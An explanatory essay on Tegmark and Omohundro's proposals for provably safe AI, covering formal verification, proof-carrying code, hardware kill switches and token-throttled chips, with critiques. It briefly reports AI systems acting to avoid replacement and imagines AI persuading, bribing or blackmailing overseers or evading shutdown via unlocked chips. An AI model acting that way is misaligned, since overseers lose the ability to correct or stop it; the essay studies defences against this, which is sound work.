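# Max Tegmark's proposals for provably safe AI and for calculating the risk of losing control

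## What are formal proofs of safety, and what is loss of control?

Provably safe AI is an approach in which people run a powerful AI system only if a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the system obeys rules they have set. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist at Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, proposed it in September 2023 in *Provably Safe Systems*. Their main worry was superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, and they argued that only mathematical proof could guarantee human control over it. Tegmark later proposed that developers should also calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before building it, much as physicists estimated the danger of igniting the atmosphere before the first nuclear test.

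Both men also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024), which widened the first proposal into a framework. It combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe and a verifier, which together bound the risk of harm. The second proposal grew out of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (April 2025), in which Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark, all at MIT, modelled how often a weaker AI succeeds in supervising a stronger one. Scalable oversight covers methods by which weaker supervisors, human or AI, oversee stronger AI systems. In the nested form, each trusted AI oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Tegmark calls the probability that superintelligence escapes human control the Compton constant. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues including Tegmark, returned to proof. It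 tests whether language models can write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct.

### Loss of control and alignment

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Published definitions differ on whether control must also be hard to regain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If an AI agent ran uncontrolled for a week until somebody found the server and unplugged it, that would arguably count under the European definition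 but would not count under the other. Anyone estimating the probability of loss of control has to choose a definition first.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for the severe kind of loss of control. AI systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI systems are not yet capable enough for a loss of control, although in certain scenarios they have used their limited capabilities, for example to avoid being replaced. People could also lose control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system, or by gradually handing over economic and political influence to AI.

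Alignment is commonly defined as the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Scientists know little about what goals today's systems have, if they have any, so in practice alignment researchers work on behaviour. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, and developers try to reduce misalignment with further training. Tegmark and Omohundro consider such training valuable but inadequate, partly because malicious users can get hold of open AI models and alter them. Proof appeals to them because a person can check a proof without knowing whether the AI that produced it is aligned.

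### What a proof covers

A formal specification is a requirement written in a logical language precise enough for a machine to check. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design meets its specification. A very simple example is a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers, which is the first exercise in the beginners' guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

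Call the inputs *a* and *b* and the result *c*. "Return the larger number" then becomes two conditions: *c* is at least as large as each input, and *c* is equal to one of them. In Dafny the specification and a program that meets it look like this:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  ensures c >= a && c >= b
  ensures c == a || c == b
{
  if a >= b { return a; } else { return b; }
}
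```

The lines that begin with "ensures" are postconditions, statements that must hold whenever the function finishes. The sign && means "and", and || means "or". A specification can also contain preconditions, which restrict the permitted inputs, but this one needs none because any two whole numbers have a maximum. The part between the braces is the program.

The proof has two cases. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the program returns *a*, so *c* equals one of the inputs and is at least as large as both. If *a* is smaller than *b*, the program returns *b*, and the same reasoning applies with the letters exchanged. Every pair of whole numbers falls under one of these cases, so both conditions hold for every input, including pairs that nobody has tried.

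A tester would run the function on sample pairs instead. If each input is a 32-bit number, there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, roughly 18 billion billion, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than 580 years to test them all. A program that goes wrong only when *a* is 48,211,907 would pass almost any set of tests people are likely to write, but an attempt to prove it correct would fail. Bursuc and colleagues repeat the old complaint that testing can usually show the presence of bugs but not their absence. One of their examples is Shellshock, a security hole in a basic component of Unix that went unnoticed for 25 years.

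Without its second condition, the specification would require only that *c* be at least as large as each input, which may still look like a fair description of a maximum. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give a wrong program that meets this requirement by adding the absolute values of the two numbers. For 3 and 5 it returns 8. The sum of the absolute values is never smaller than either input, so the proof of compliance is valid. If only the second condition were kept, a program that always returns *a* would pass. In general, as the notes point out, infinitely many programs satisfy almost any specification, and whoever writes the specification has to exclude the unwanted programs without having seen them.

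This also happens outside the classroom. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the specifications they had translated from one language to another, they found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. The AI translation had dropped content from some of these, and in others the human author had failed to capture the plain-English description. The University of Maryland's *Dafny Basics* tells students that a verified program needs no further testing, which is true only if the specification is right. For some of their tasks, Bursuc and colleagues ran ordinary tests after verification as an extra check.

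Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification meets people's needs. A proof provides only verification. The two conditions for a maximum are easy to validate, but Tegmark and Omohundro concede that "don't drive humanity extinct" is much more complex to specify. They suggest starting with easier requirements, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

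### Finding a proof and checking one

A proof assistant is software that helps a person build a formal proof. Lean is an interactive proof assistant in which the user states a theorem and supplies commands that build the proof, and the software checks the result. Dafny, which is often mentioned alongside Lean, instead passes the conditions that need proof to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints when the solver can't prove them. If Dafny rejects a program, either the program does not match its specification or the solver could not find the proof, and it can be difficult to tell which.

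Finding a formal proof is hard because it means searching through possible strings of symbols, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of only two symbols, there are about 10³⁰ strings of length 100. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest shrinking the search by splitting the goal into smaller ones. Two separate searches for proofs of length 50 cover only about 2 × 10¹⁵ strings in total, but a person or an AI still has to think of the right intermediate goal.

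A proof checker is a small program that tests whether every step of a given proof follows the rules. In Metamath, a computer language for mathematical proofs, each step must apply an axiom or a previously proved statement, and the basic operation is substitution, which replaces a variable with an expression. The checker confirms that each substitution yields what is written in the proof. This requires no search, and the time it takes grows only in proportion to the proof's length. Raph Levien wrote such a checker in about 300 lines of the programming language Python, few enough for one person to read and understand. It could still contain a mistake, so the Metamath community routinely runs five checkers, written by different people in five programming languages, on its main library of more than 40,000 proofs.

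In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compared a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognise. He and Omohundro hope this asymmetry will let people use an AI that nobody trusts. The AI may write the program and the proof, both far too long for a human to follow, as long as it does not write the proof checker and humans keep control of the specification.

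The 300-line figure makes the general case look a little simpler than it is. A checker can be that short because Metamath proofs leave nothing out, whereas a Dafny user also relies on the automatic solver, a far larger piece of software. No checker, however small, can correct a bad theorem. Given the weakened specification of the maximum and a correct proof, a checker will approve the program that returns 8 for 3 and 5.

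### seL4, a kernel verified by hand

Human experts had verified real software long before language models could help. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is a stripped-down operating system core. The core has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can bring down everything that runs on top. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always behave as an abstract specification prescribes. Their proof was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of code. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and groundwork that later projects could reuse.

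Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation of the kernel to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects. Verification exposed another 144. Many were slips such as typing errors, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Klein and colleagues stated that they had assumed the correctness of the hardware, the compiler (the program that turns C into machine instructions), 600 lines of low-level code and the code that starts the kernel. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler. The proofs now run to well over a million lines, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, but they still cover only configurations with a single processor core, and they don't protect against faulty hardware or secrets that leak through the timing of operations. In the second half of 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced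 a release with security fixes and thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems. The fixes it describes were to parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover.

People are still responsible for the specification here too. *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, from Trustworthy Systems, the group that made seL4, compares the specification to a contract in which a customer may have said something they did not mean. Heiser adds that researchers can prove particular properties of a specification, and have proved, for example, that seL4's specification protects confidentiality. They can never prove that a specification has every property people expect, because those expectations are informal.

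The other obstacle is the amount of work verification takes. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification ten times as large takes about a hundred times the work, and mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on AI taking over this work, and there is some evidence that it can. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system, guided by language models, that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, although people had already worked out which theorems to state.

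### The trouble with neural networks

The seL4 team designed its kernel with the proof in mind. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, and no programmer designs their inner workings that way. Training adjusts a huge number of numerical values, called weights, until the network's outputs are good, but nobody has written down the method the network uses to produce them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the algorithms inside a trained network by studying its weights and internal activity. Researchers can inspect every weight and artificial neuron, which gives them an advantage over neuroscientists. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will eventually automate this work and turn what a network has learned into proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification.

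In his 2023 talk, Tegmark described a first attempt that he made with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, then used an automated procedure to extract the algorithm it had learned as Python code. Using Dafny, they proved that this algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the training data. Tegmark called it a toy example. People already knew how to add, and addition can be specified in one line. A proof needs a formal specification, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does, such as translating, giving advice and writing essays.

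## What did Tegmark and Omohundro propose to build?

In the design Tegmark and Omohundro published in September 2023, neural networks discover useful methods, AI systems rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof attached, and powerful computers run only that code. They do not try to prove that a large neural network is itself safe. The design also covers drones, laboratory machines and chip factories, which would stay idle unless they received a valid proof that their next action complied with the rules.

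### The five parts

The authors define five terms for the parts of the design.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | Hardware, software, a social arrangement or any mixture of them that provably meets a formal specification | All of the items below |
| Proof-carrying code | Software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification | A flight program with a proof that it respects a height limit |
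| Provably compliant hardware | A device proved to act only within a formal specification | A lock that opens only with the right key, or a chip that runs only proof-carrying code |
| Provable contract | Secure hardware that permits a physical action only after checking that it complies with a formal rule | A DNA synthesis machine that checks each order before it starts |
| Provable meta-contract | Secure hardware that controls how people create and change provable contracts | A voting procedure for updating a contract |

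Proof-carrying code is the oldest of these ideas. George Necula proposed it in a 1998 thesis for modest properties such as type safety (a program never treats one kind of data as another). Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs too complicated for people to write, which would let the same method cover far more ambitious specifications.

Provable contracts would control drones, robots, chips and factories. They extend smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that automatically pay cryptocurrency once certain conditions hold. Omohundro explains in *Regulating AGI* (2025) that an AI would propose an action and submit a proof that the action meets the contract's terms. The contract's proof checker would check the proof, and the device would act only if every step was valid. Contracts could also accept cryptographic signatures or zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without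 revealing the data behind it. A laboratory might use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a DNA sequence is not on a banned list without disclosing the sequence.

A delivery drone can illustrate how the parts fit together. Its chip is provably compliant hardware, so it runs only proof-carrying code. The operating system and the flight program are both proof-carrying code, and the flight program's proof shows that it never steers the drone above 120 metres. A provable contract between the program and the motors checks each flight plan against the rules for the area. If the city wants to lower the limit to 100 metres, a provable meta-contract specifies who may vote and how many votes the change needs. A higher meta-contract can require every contract to obey local law, and at the top Tegmark and Omohundro imagine one that encodes basic human values. They do not draft it, and they leave open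 the question of which existing principles, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, anyone could make precise enough to serve as a specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro define provably compliant hardware in two slightly different ways. In one place it is any device that provably meets a specification, and in another it is a device governed by a provable contract. Under the first, broader definition, a good enough lock qualifies even without a proof checker inside. Under either definition, the device itself ensures compliance. People keep an ordinary contract partly because a court may punish them if they don't, but a provably compliant chip would be physically unable to run a forbidden program. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to a law of nature, although a chip is manufactured and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the physical model behind it.

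### Three steps and four tasks

Tegmark and Omohundro propose three steps toward such a world. First, AI discovers algorithms and knowledge, as machine learning already does. Second, AI implements them as proof-carrying code. Third, industry adopts a global standard under which powerful hardware and its operating systems run only code that comes with a proof that it meets the required specifications, which are stricter where the risk is greater.

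Producing proof-carrying code involves four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the program and finding the proof. People traditionally did all four. By 2023 machine learning had surpassed people at discovering algorithms in areas such as translation and image generation, but the algorithms it found were hidden in a network's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro regarded the program and the proof as the hard parts. They want AI to produce both, preferably together, because writing a program alongside its proof is often easier than proving something about finished code.

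Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to control the specification, with AI helping to ensure it includes every property people care about. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, Peter McCluskey's 2023 review of the proposal, a reader asked where anyone would get an AI trustworthy enough to turn "no one can fly this plane into a building" into logic. Omohundro replied that the plan doesn't depend on a trusted AI, since anyone can check a proof, whoever wrote it. McCluskey answered that he accepted this for proofs but expected to need an AI to generate the right specifications.

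McCluskey's argument is stronger here, because a proof checker cannot tell whether a specification is the right one. In a later essay, Omohundro proposes using language models to translate engineers' existing manuals and textbooks into formal language (autoformalization). He reports that the formal versions are four to ten times as long as the originals. Anyone approving the formal version of a 100-page safety manual would therefore have to read 400 to 1,000 pages of logic. They could use AI to read it, but they would then be relying on the AI's judgement again.

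### Learning with neural networks, running ordinary code

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful AI systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, a view they describe as controversial. They consider the inner workings of language models far too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would still help to discover knowledge, write programs and search for proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are better suited to learning than program text is, but that conventional software could run what the networks learn. During training, a small change to one weight produces a small change in the network's errors, so the training procedure can calculate which direction reduces the errors and repeatedly adjust all the weights a little that way. By contrast, changing one character of a Python program will often make it crash or do something unrelated, so a search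 for a good program has to try candidates from an exponentially large set. Once training ends, however, the weights stay fixed, and the network is only one of many ways to carry out a massively parallel calculation. If people can find out what the calculation is, conventional software can perform it on the same chips, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance.

They suggest that the conventional version may even be more efficient. They cite a study, co-written by Tegmark, in which neural networks did worse than older methods at low-dimensional interpolation, which means estimating values between known data points. That task is very different from holding a conversation. The claim seems sound for skills that rely on a short algorithm, such as addition or sorting, but it is much less certain for skills that may consist of millions of small regularities. Another reader of McCluskey's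 review doubted that intuitive reasoning has any simpler form than a mass of weighted links between concepts.

In his 2023 talk, Tegmark predicted that the vast majority of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model would turn out to store facts. Engineers could then move the facts into a database and prove theorems only about the small part that contains algorithms. If he is right about the proportions, they would have much less to verify. This would not guarantee good answers, because a program proven to look things up correctly will still return any false entries in the database.

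The first step is to extract the algorithm from the network. One way is for the AI to write what it knows as code, and eventually to write the proofs as well. Human brains are also black boxes, yet scientists can write equations for how objects fall. But humans are the only species that does this at all well, and Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need to reach at least the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it can convert all its knowledge into code. AGI is usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In that case, the method would start to work only after developers had built the AGI they wanted to make safe, which some researchers think would be too late.

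The alternative is for a separate AI to analyze the network using automated mechanistic interpretability, which Tegmark and Omohundro also call artificial neuroscience, so the network doesn't need to understand itself. They hope that such tools will first diagnose whether a network is trustworthy, then make it more trustworthy, and finally guarantee that it is. The binary addition example in Tegmark's talk used this approach.

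Self-explanation had earlier been a worry, but in a November 2025 talk Tegmark was hopeful about it. He said that cats can't code, while people can code up a modest fraction of what they know. He conjectured that this fraction keeps growing with intelligence, so that an AI close to superintelligence would be very good at exporting its knowledge as provably safe code. He offered no measurements, and two examples are weak evidence of a trend. The conjecture also leaves the problem of timing unsolved, because a nearly superintelligent network that nobody has proved safe must exist and run before anyone can extract anything from it.

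McCluskey noticed that this conflicts with the hardware rule. Training a network means running it, so his first reaction was that nobody could train a new network on powerful chips if those chips ran only proved code. The one possible solution he saw was for the training software to carry a proof that no information about the network leaves the training run except through the process that tests its safety. The specification would then cover containment but not the network's behaviour. That may be easier to prove, but developers could not experiment with a failed network to learn why its proof failed. McCluskey still gave the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the world coordinated to require it.

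### Checkpoints against a biological attack

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate how the parts would work together with a scenario from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside published earlier in 2023. In the scenario, a terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, releases it from drones and spreads its message with social media bots.

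The group would face a check at each stage. A biochemical design system would release no design without a proof that it is safe for humans. If the group tried a different AI, the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres, the chips that run most modern AI, would not execute a program without a safety certificate. Chip plants would sell only GPUs that make this check. Even if the group obtained a design, the laboratory's DNA synthesis machine would not run, and the drones would not take off, without their own proofs of safety. Bots could not post without proof that they were human.

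Any one of the barriers would stop the attack if it held, except the check on bots, which comes too late. But some barriers are much harder to specify than others. A rule that each order must carry a licensed laboratory's digital signature is easy to write, but nobody has a formal definition of a biological design that is safe for humans, and critics doubt that anyone can produce one. Omohundro's comments under McCluskey's review are more modest than the scenario. He expects the first provable contracts to be digitally checkable versions of existing rules, such as those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biohazard laboratories.

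The checkpoints also have to be nearly universal, because the group could avoid several of them at once by using an old GPU and an unguarded synthesis machine.

Tegmark and Omohundro distrust human guards, who could enforce many of the same rules. They expect advanced AI to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and a small group with the power to cause a catastrophe is an obvious target. They don't want AI to hold that power either, so they would leave the decision to secure hardware that follows conditions people set in advance. Some of the components already exist. Apple devices store secret keys in a separate section of the chip, and some shielded devices erase their keys when their sensors detect tampering.

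### Clocks, fences and tokens

Several of the applications they list restrict when, where or how long an AI can run. "Mortal AI" would have an expiry date, which the chip would check against its own secure clock. Geofenced AI would run only in permitted places, with a secure satellite-navigation module in the hardware checking its location. Chips running throttled AI would slow down or stop without a steady supply of cryptographic tokens.

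The token idea came from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who sketched several versions in *Crypto-fed Computation* (2022). In the simplest, a chip has a digital wallet and must spend tokens from it to compute. Aguirre was unsure whether the chip could reliably tell a real payment from a forged confirmation. Another version needs no payments. The manufacturer picks a random text and a long list of secret numbers, combines the text with each number, and puts each combination through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform and practically impossible to reverse. The chip stores the text and the results, and an outside controller keeps the secret numbers. When the controller sends a number, the chip repeats the calculation. If the result is on its list, the chip unlocks a fixed amount of computing and erases the entry. If each number unlocked an hour of computing, a chip with 40,000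 entries could run for a total of about four and a half years before stopping permanently.

A chip could also request more tokens than it needed and save them up, as Aguirre pointed out. Tegmark and Omohundro's kill switch would prevent this by making tokens expire soon after issue. If tokens last an hour, the issuer can stop issuing them and every system that depends on them will shut down within an hour. The two compare this to dangerous bacteria that laboratories breed to need a rare chemical, so that the bacteria die if they escape. A regulator could issue tokens to a project it had approved, and the project would distribute them among its own chips.

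For this part of the design, engineers would have to prove things about the lock and its cryptography, but not about the AI. The lock and its cryptography are small and designed by people, and the lock would work just as well on a chip running an ordinary neural network. That makes this the most practical of the 2023 proposals. But it protects less than proof-carrying code, because the AI can do anything until somebody notices and stops the tokens. An AI might persuade the issuer to keep issuing them, and copies on chips without locks would keep running. Aguirre listed chips without locks among the obstacles, along with the question of why anyone would buy hardware that lets outsiders switch it off.

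US politicians from both parties have since proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost at least $100 million to train (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). The bill was still in committee in September 2026. Cutting the electricity is not a dependable substitute. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that US authorities could not lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that backup power had kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A chip that needed fresh tokens to run would stop without them, whatever its source of power.

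Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described nearly the same device to Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). Each chip in a data centre would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. He considers an AI kill switch more an aspiration than a reality at present. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that companies would have little incentive to use a kill switch even if they had one, because a shutdown costs them money and lets competitors get ahead.

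A weaker form of the geofence is closer to use. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, to catch smugglers. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged such checks feasible at a non-trivial cost but found significant shortcomings.

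The Semiconductor Industry Association has said the bill's requirements might not be feasible. But its member Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Foster's account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had told Reuters in 2025 that he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The draft act does not go that far. It avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves performance throttling for later study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Tegmark and Omohundro's geofence would make a chip stop working outside its permitted area, while the act would only help officials find the chip.

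They also ask whether hardware could enforce the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the information and resources it needs for its job. Nvidia announced something similar in September 2026. Lacsina reports in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (2026) that Nvidia's software permits an AI agent nothing by default, and that a watchdog called Sentry, which runs on a separate processor, can stop an agent within milliseconds if it crosses its limits. Sentry works outside the AI and enforces rules that people set beforehand, as a provable contract would, but it doesn't require proof that an action is safe.

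### Where they would start

Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Controlling the chips would also let people limit how fast the most advanced AI develops.

Meanwhile, programmers could work on software whose specifications are fairly easy to write. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest verifying protection against intruders, the Ethereum blockchain, so that AI cannot steal cryptocurrency on a massive scale, and encrypted communication, including the procedures for resetting passwords and moving an account to a new device. Tegmark said in 2025 that his team was verifying the messaging app Signal. The two also list critical infrastructure, and as an example of a weakness that could be exploited without superintelligence, they cite a report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised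 launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros.

Omohundro adds coarse guardrails that nearly every program should satisfy, such as never reading or writing outside its own memory, never exposing private information and never getting stuck in an endless loop. People could write these once and reuse them everywhere. He also believes that coarse constraints are enough to prevent existentially bad outcomes. But a program can respect its memory limits while carrying out a harmful plan, so at least some of the constraints would have to concern physical actions.

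In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) proposed small demonstrations, such as a provably secure camera system. They argued that societies tend to act only after a disaster, and that a serious AI attack on a power grid or the financial system would create sudden demand for infrastructure already shown to work.

### What the authors concede

The 2023 paper ends with answers to six objections. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that people could neither produce nor understand a proof about something as complicated as a large language model, but they reply that people need to understand only the specification and the proof checker. This argument is sound for the checker, but it assumes that the specification stays short enough to understand, which is doubtful if it has to describe a biohazard laboratory.

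Tegmark and Omohundro argue that testing cannot guarantee safety, which supports their larger argument that safety requires proof. They also argue that checking proofs would not slow computers down, because an operating system could remember which programs it has already checked and check each only once. That works for programs, but a provable contract that checks individual actions would still need a new proof for each new action, and the delay could matter for a drone in flight.

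Some object that automating all this would take decades. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that most AI researchers had said the same about GPT-4's abilities only a few years earlier. The analogy shows that confident pessimism can be wrong, and AI has since become much better at writing proofs. The last objection is that work on provable safety is premature while nobody can formally specify "don't harm humans". They again point to the gains from easier targets. Those gains are a good reason to begin, but they don't show that anyone will ever be able to write the harder specification.

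## Is mathematical proof the only way to control a superintelligence?

Tegmark and Omohundro admit that their proposal is complicated and that some of its parts don't exist yet. They think it is worth a fortune anyway. World output in 2023 was about $105 trillion, and they ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion, or $50 trillion. Spending on that scale makes sense only if nothing cheaper would work, and the subtitle of their paper calls proof "the only path to controllable AGI". Their argument runs as follows:

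1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every statement that is true in all models has a proof.
2. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious AI, or one that a malicious person controls, will use it.
4. Evidence of safety short of a proof can mislead people, because an adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs.
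5. Humanity therefore needs infrastructure with explicit proofs of safety.

### Does a missing proof mean there is a flaw?

Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem is about first-order logic, the standard language for stating axioms about a collection of objects. A model of some axioms is any collection of objects for which all the axioms hold. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every model of the axioms can be proved from them, so a statement that can't be proved from them is false in at least one model.

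That model need not be the one people care about. The usual axioms of arithmetic hold for the ordinary whole numbers, but they also hold for stranger collections that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers". If a statement is true of every ordinary number but fails in one of these collections, the axioms cannot prove it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that such statements exist for any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list. So the completeness theorem alone does not show that a machine has a flaw when a property of it has no proof.

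Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a safety property of a finite machine, such as a real computer, either has a proof or can fail, because in principle every reachable state can be checked. Take a traffic-light controller with ten bits of memory, which can be in 1,024 states. An engineer can start from its initial state, mark every state it could enter next, whatever its sensors detect, and continue until no new states appear. If no marked state shows green in both directions, the completed list is a proof of safety. If one does, the list contains a route to a collision. This method doesn't need Gödel's completeness theorem, but the theorem leads to the same result when axioms describe a finite machine completely, because all models of those axioms are then copies of one another.

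The difficulty is the length of the proof. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a machine can be in. A machine with 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has tens of billions of bits. Sometimes a proof can avoid checking every case, as the proof for the maximum function did when it covered 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs with only two cases. But the completeness theorem doesn't guarantee a short proof, and some true safety properties may have only proofs that are too long for anyone to write down.

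In practice, a regulator would learn only that somebody had searched for a proof and failed, not that no proof exists. The search can fail even for a perfectly safe machine if the shortest proof is astronomically long. Even a violation of the specification may be harmless. If a specification forbids a drone from ever rising above 120 metres, and a gust could lift it to 121, nobody can prove that the drone meets the specification, but that doesn't make the drone dangerous.

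### A flaw that nobody can find

A system can also have a flaw that no adversary is able to find. For example, a safe might open only for one randomly chosen 128-bit key, with a wrong guess revealing only that it was wrong. Nobody can prove that a burglar without the key will never get in, because the burglar might guess it on the first try. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying them all would take more than ten trillion years, hundreds of times the age of the universe. A superintelligence could guess faster than a person, but its intelligence would not otherwise help, because a random key has no pattern to work out.

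Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that proof can handle the imaginary safe, given a better specification. It is easy to prove that a million guesses will open the safe with a probability of at most a million in 2¹²⁸. One of the research problems Tegmark and Omohundro set is to develop proofs of this kind, which show that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below a chosen limit. But anyone who accepts a tiny probability of failure no longer holds that every possible violation is intolerable. It then matters a great deal how hard a flaw is to find, and the completeness theorem has no bearing on that.

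### Cryptography without proofs

Real cryptography usually gives an attacker more to work with than the safe does. In RSA, anyone can see a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who works out the primes can read the messages. RSA is secure only if ordinary computers have no fast way to find the primes. Nobody has proved that they have none, but people believe it because mathematicians have looked for a fast method for decades and failed. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky.

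Most of the proofs cryptographers publish are conditional. A typical one shows that anyone who could forge a digital signature could also solve a certain mathematical problem quickly, so the signature is secure if the problem is hard. Tegmark and Omohundro present theoretical cryptography as the model for secure hardware, and their provable contracts would accept signatures and zero-knowledge proofs. Their design therefore depends in part on assumptions that nobody has proved. Suppose a DNA synthesis machine comes with a flawless proof that it makes only sequences bearing a licensed laboratory's signature. An AI that learned to forge the signature could get the machine to make a virus, even though the proof would still be correct.

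AI has started to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Researchers found the attack with the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, the attack takes only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and confirm that it recovers keys. The attack did not affect any system in use.

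A more serious announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing its own unreleased models, each company had found flaws in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are mathematical and "have always existed". The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which use different mathematics. They said they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

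This is the best real example so far of the third step in Tegmark and Omohundro's argument. People were relying on flawed algorithms, and AI found flaws that human experts had not made public. The long record of failed attacks had reflected the attackers' limits as much as the algorithms' strength. It would therefore be risky to trust a system to withstand a superintelligence merely because people had failed to break it.

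Yet nobody responded by switching to cryptography with an unconditional proof of security, because none exists that could do the same job. The new standards also rest on unproved assumptions. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their research by arguing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", the kind of trust Tegmark and Omohundro consider inadequate. Like the companies, Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that confidence should come from systems that withstand rigorous scrutiny and adapt to new discoveries. Her example is a separate set of results that Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the regular grids of points on which much post-quantum encryption depends. The results include a new quantum attack on certain lattices,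 but it would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use.

The defenders also found the December flaws in time to replace the algorithms. That is a kind of control, though not a guaranteed one, and it might not work against an AI that found a flaw first and kept it secret.

Tegmark and Omohundro could avoid hardness assumptions in a few places. Two parties who share enough random secret numbers in advance can encrypt and authenticate messages securely without relying on unproved mathematics. But they must deliver the numbers physically and keep replacing them, which might be practical for a missile silo but not for every drone and graphics chip in the world.

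### What counts as a guarantee

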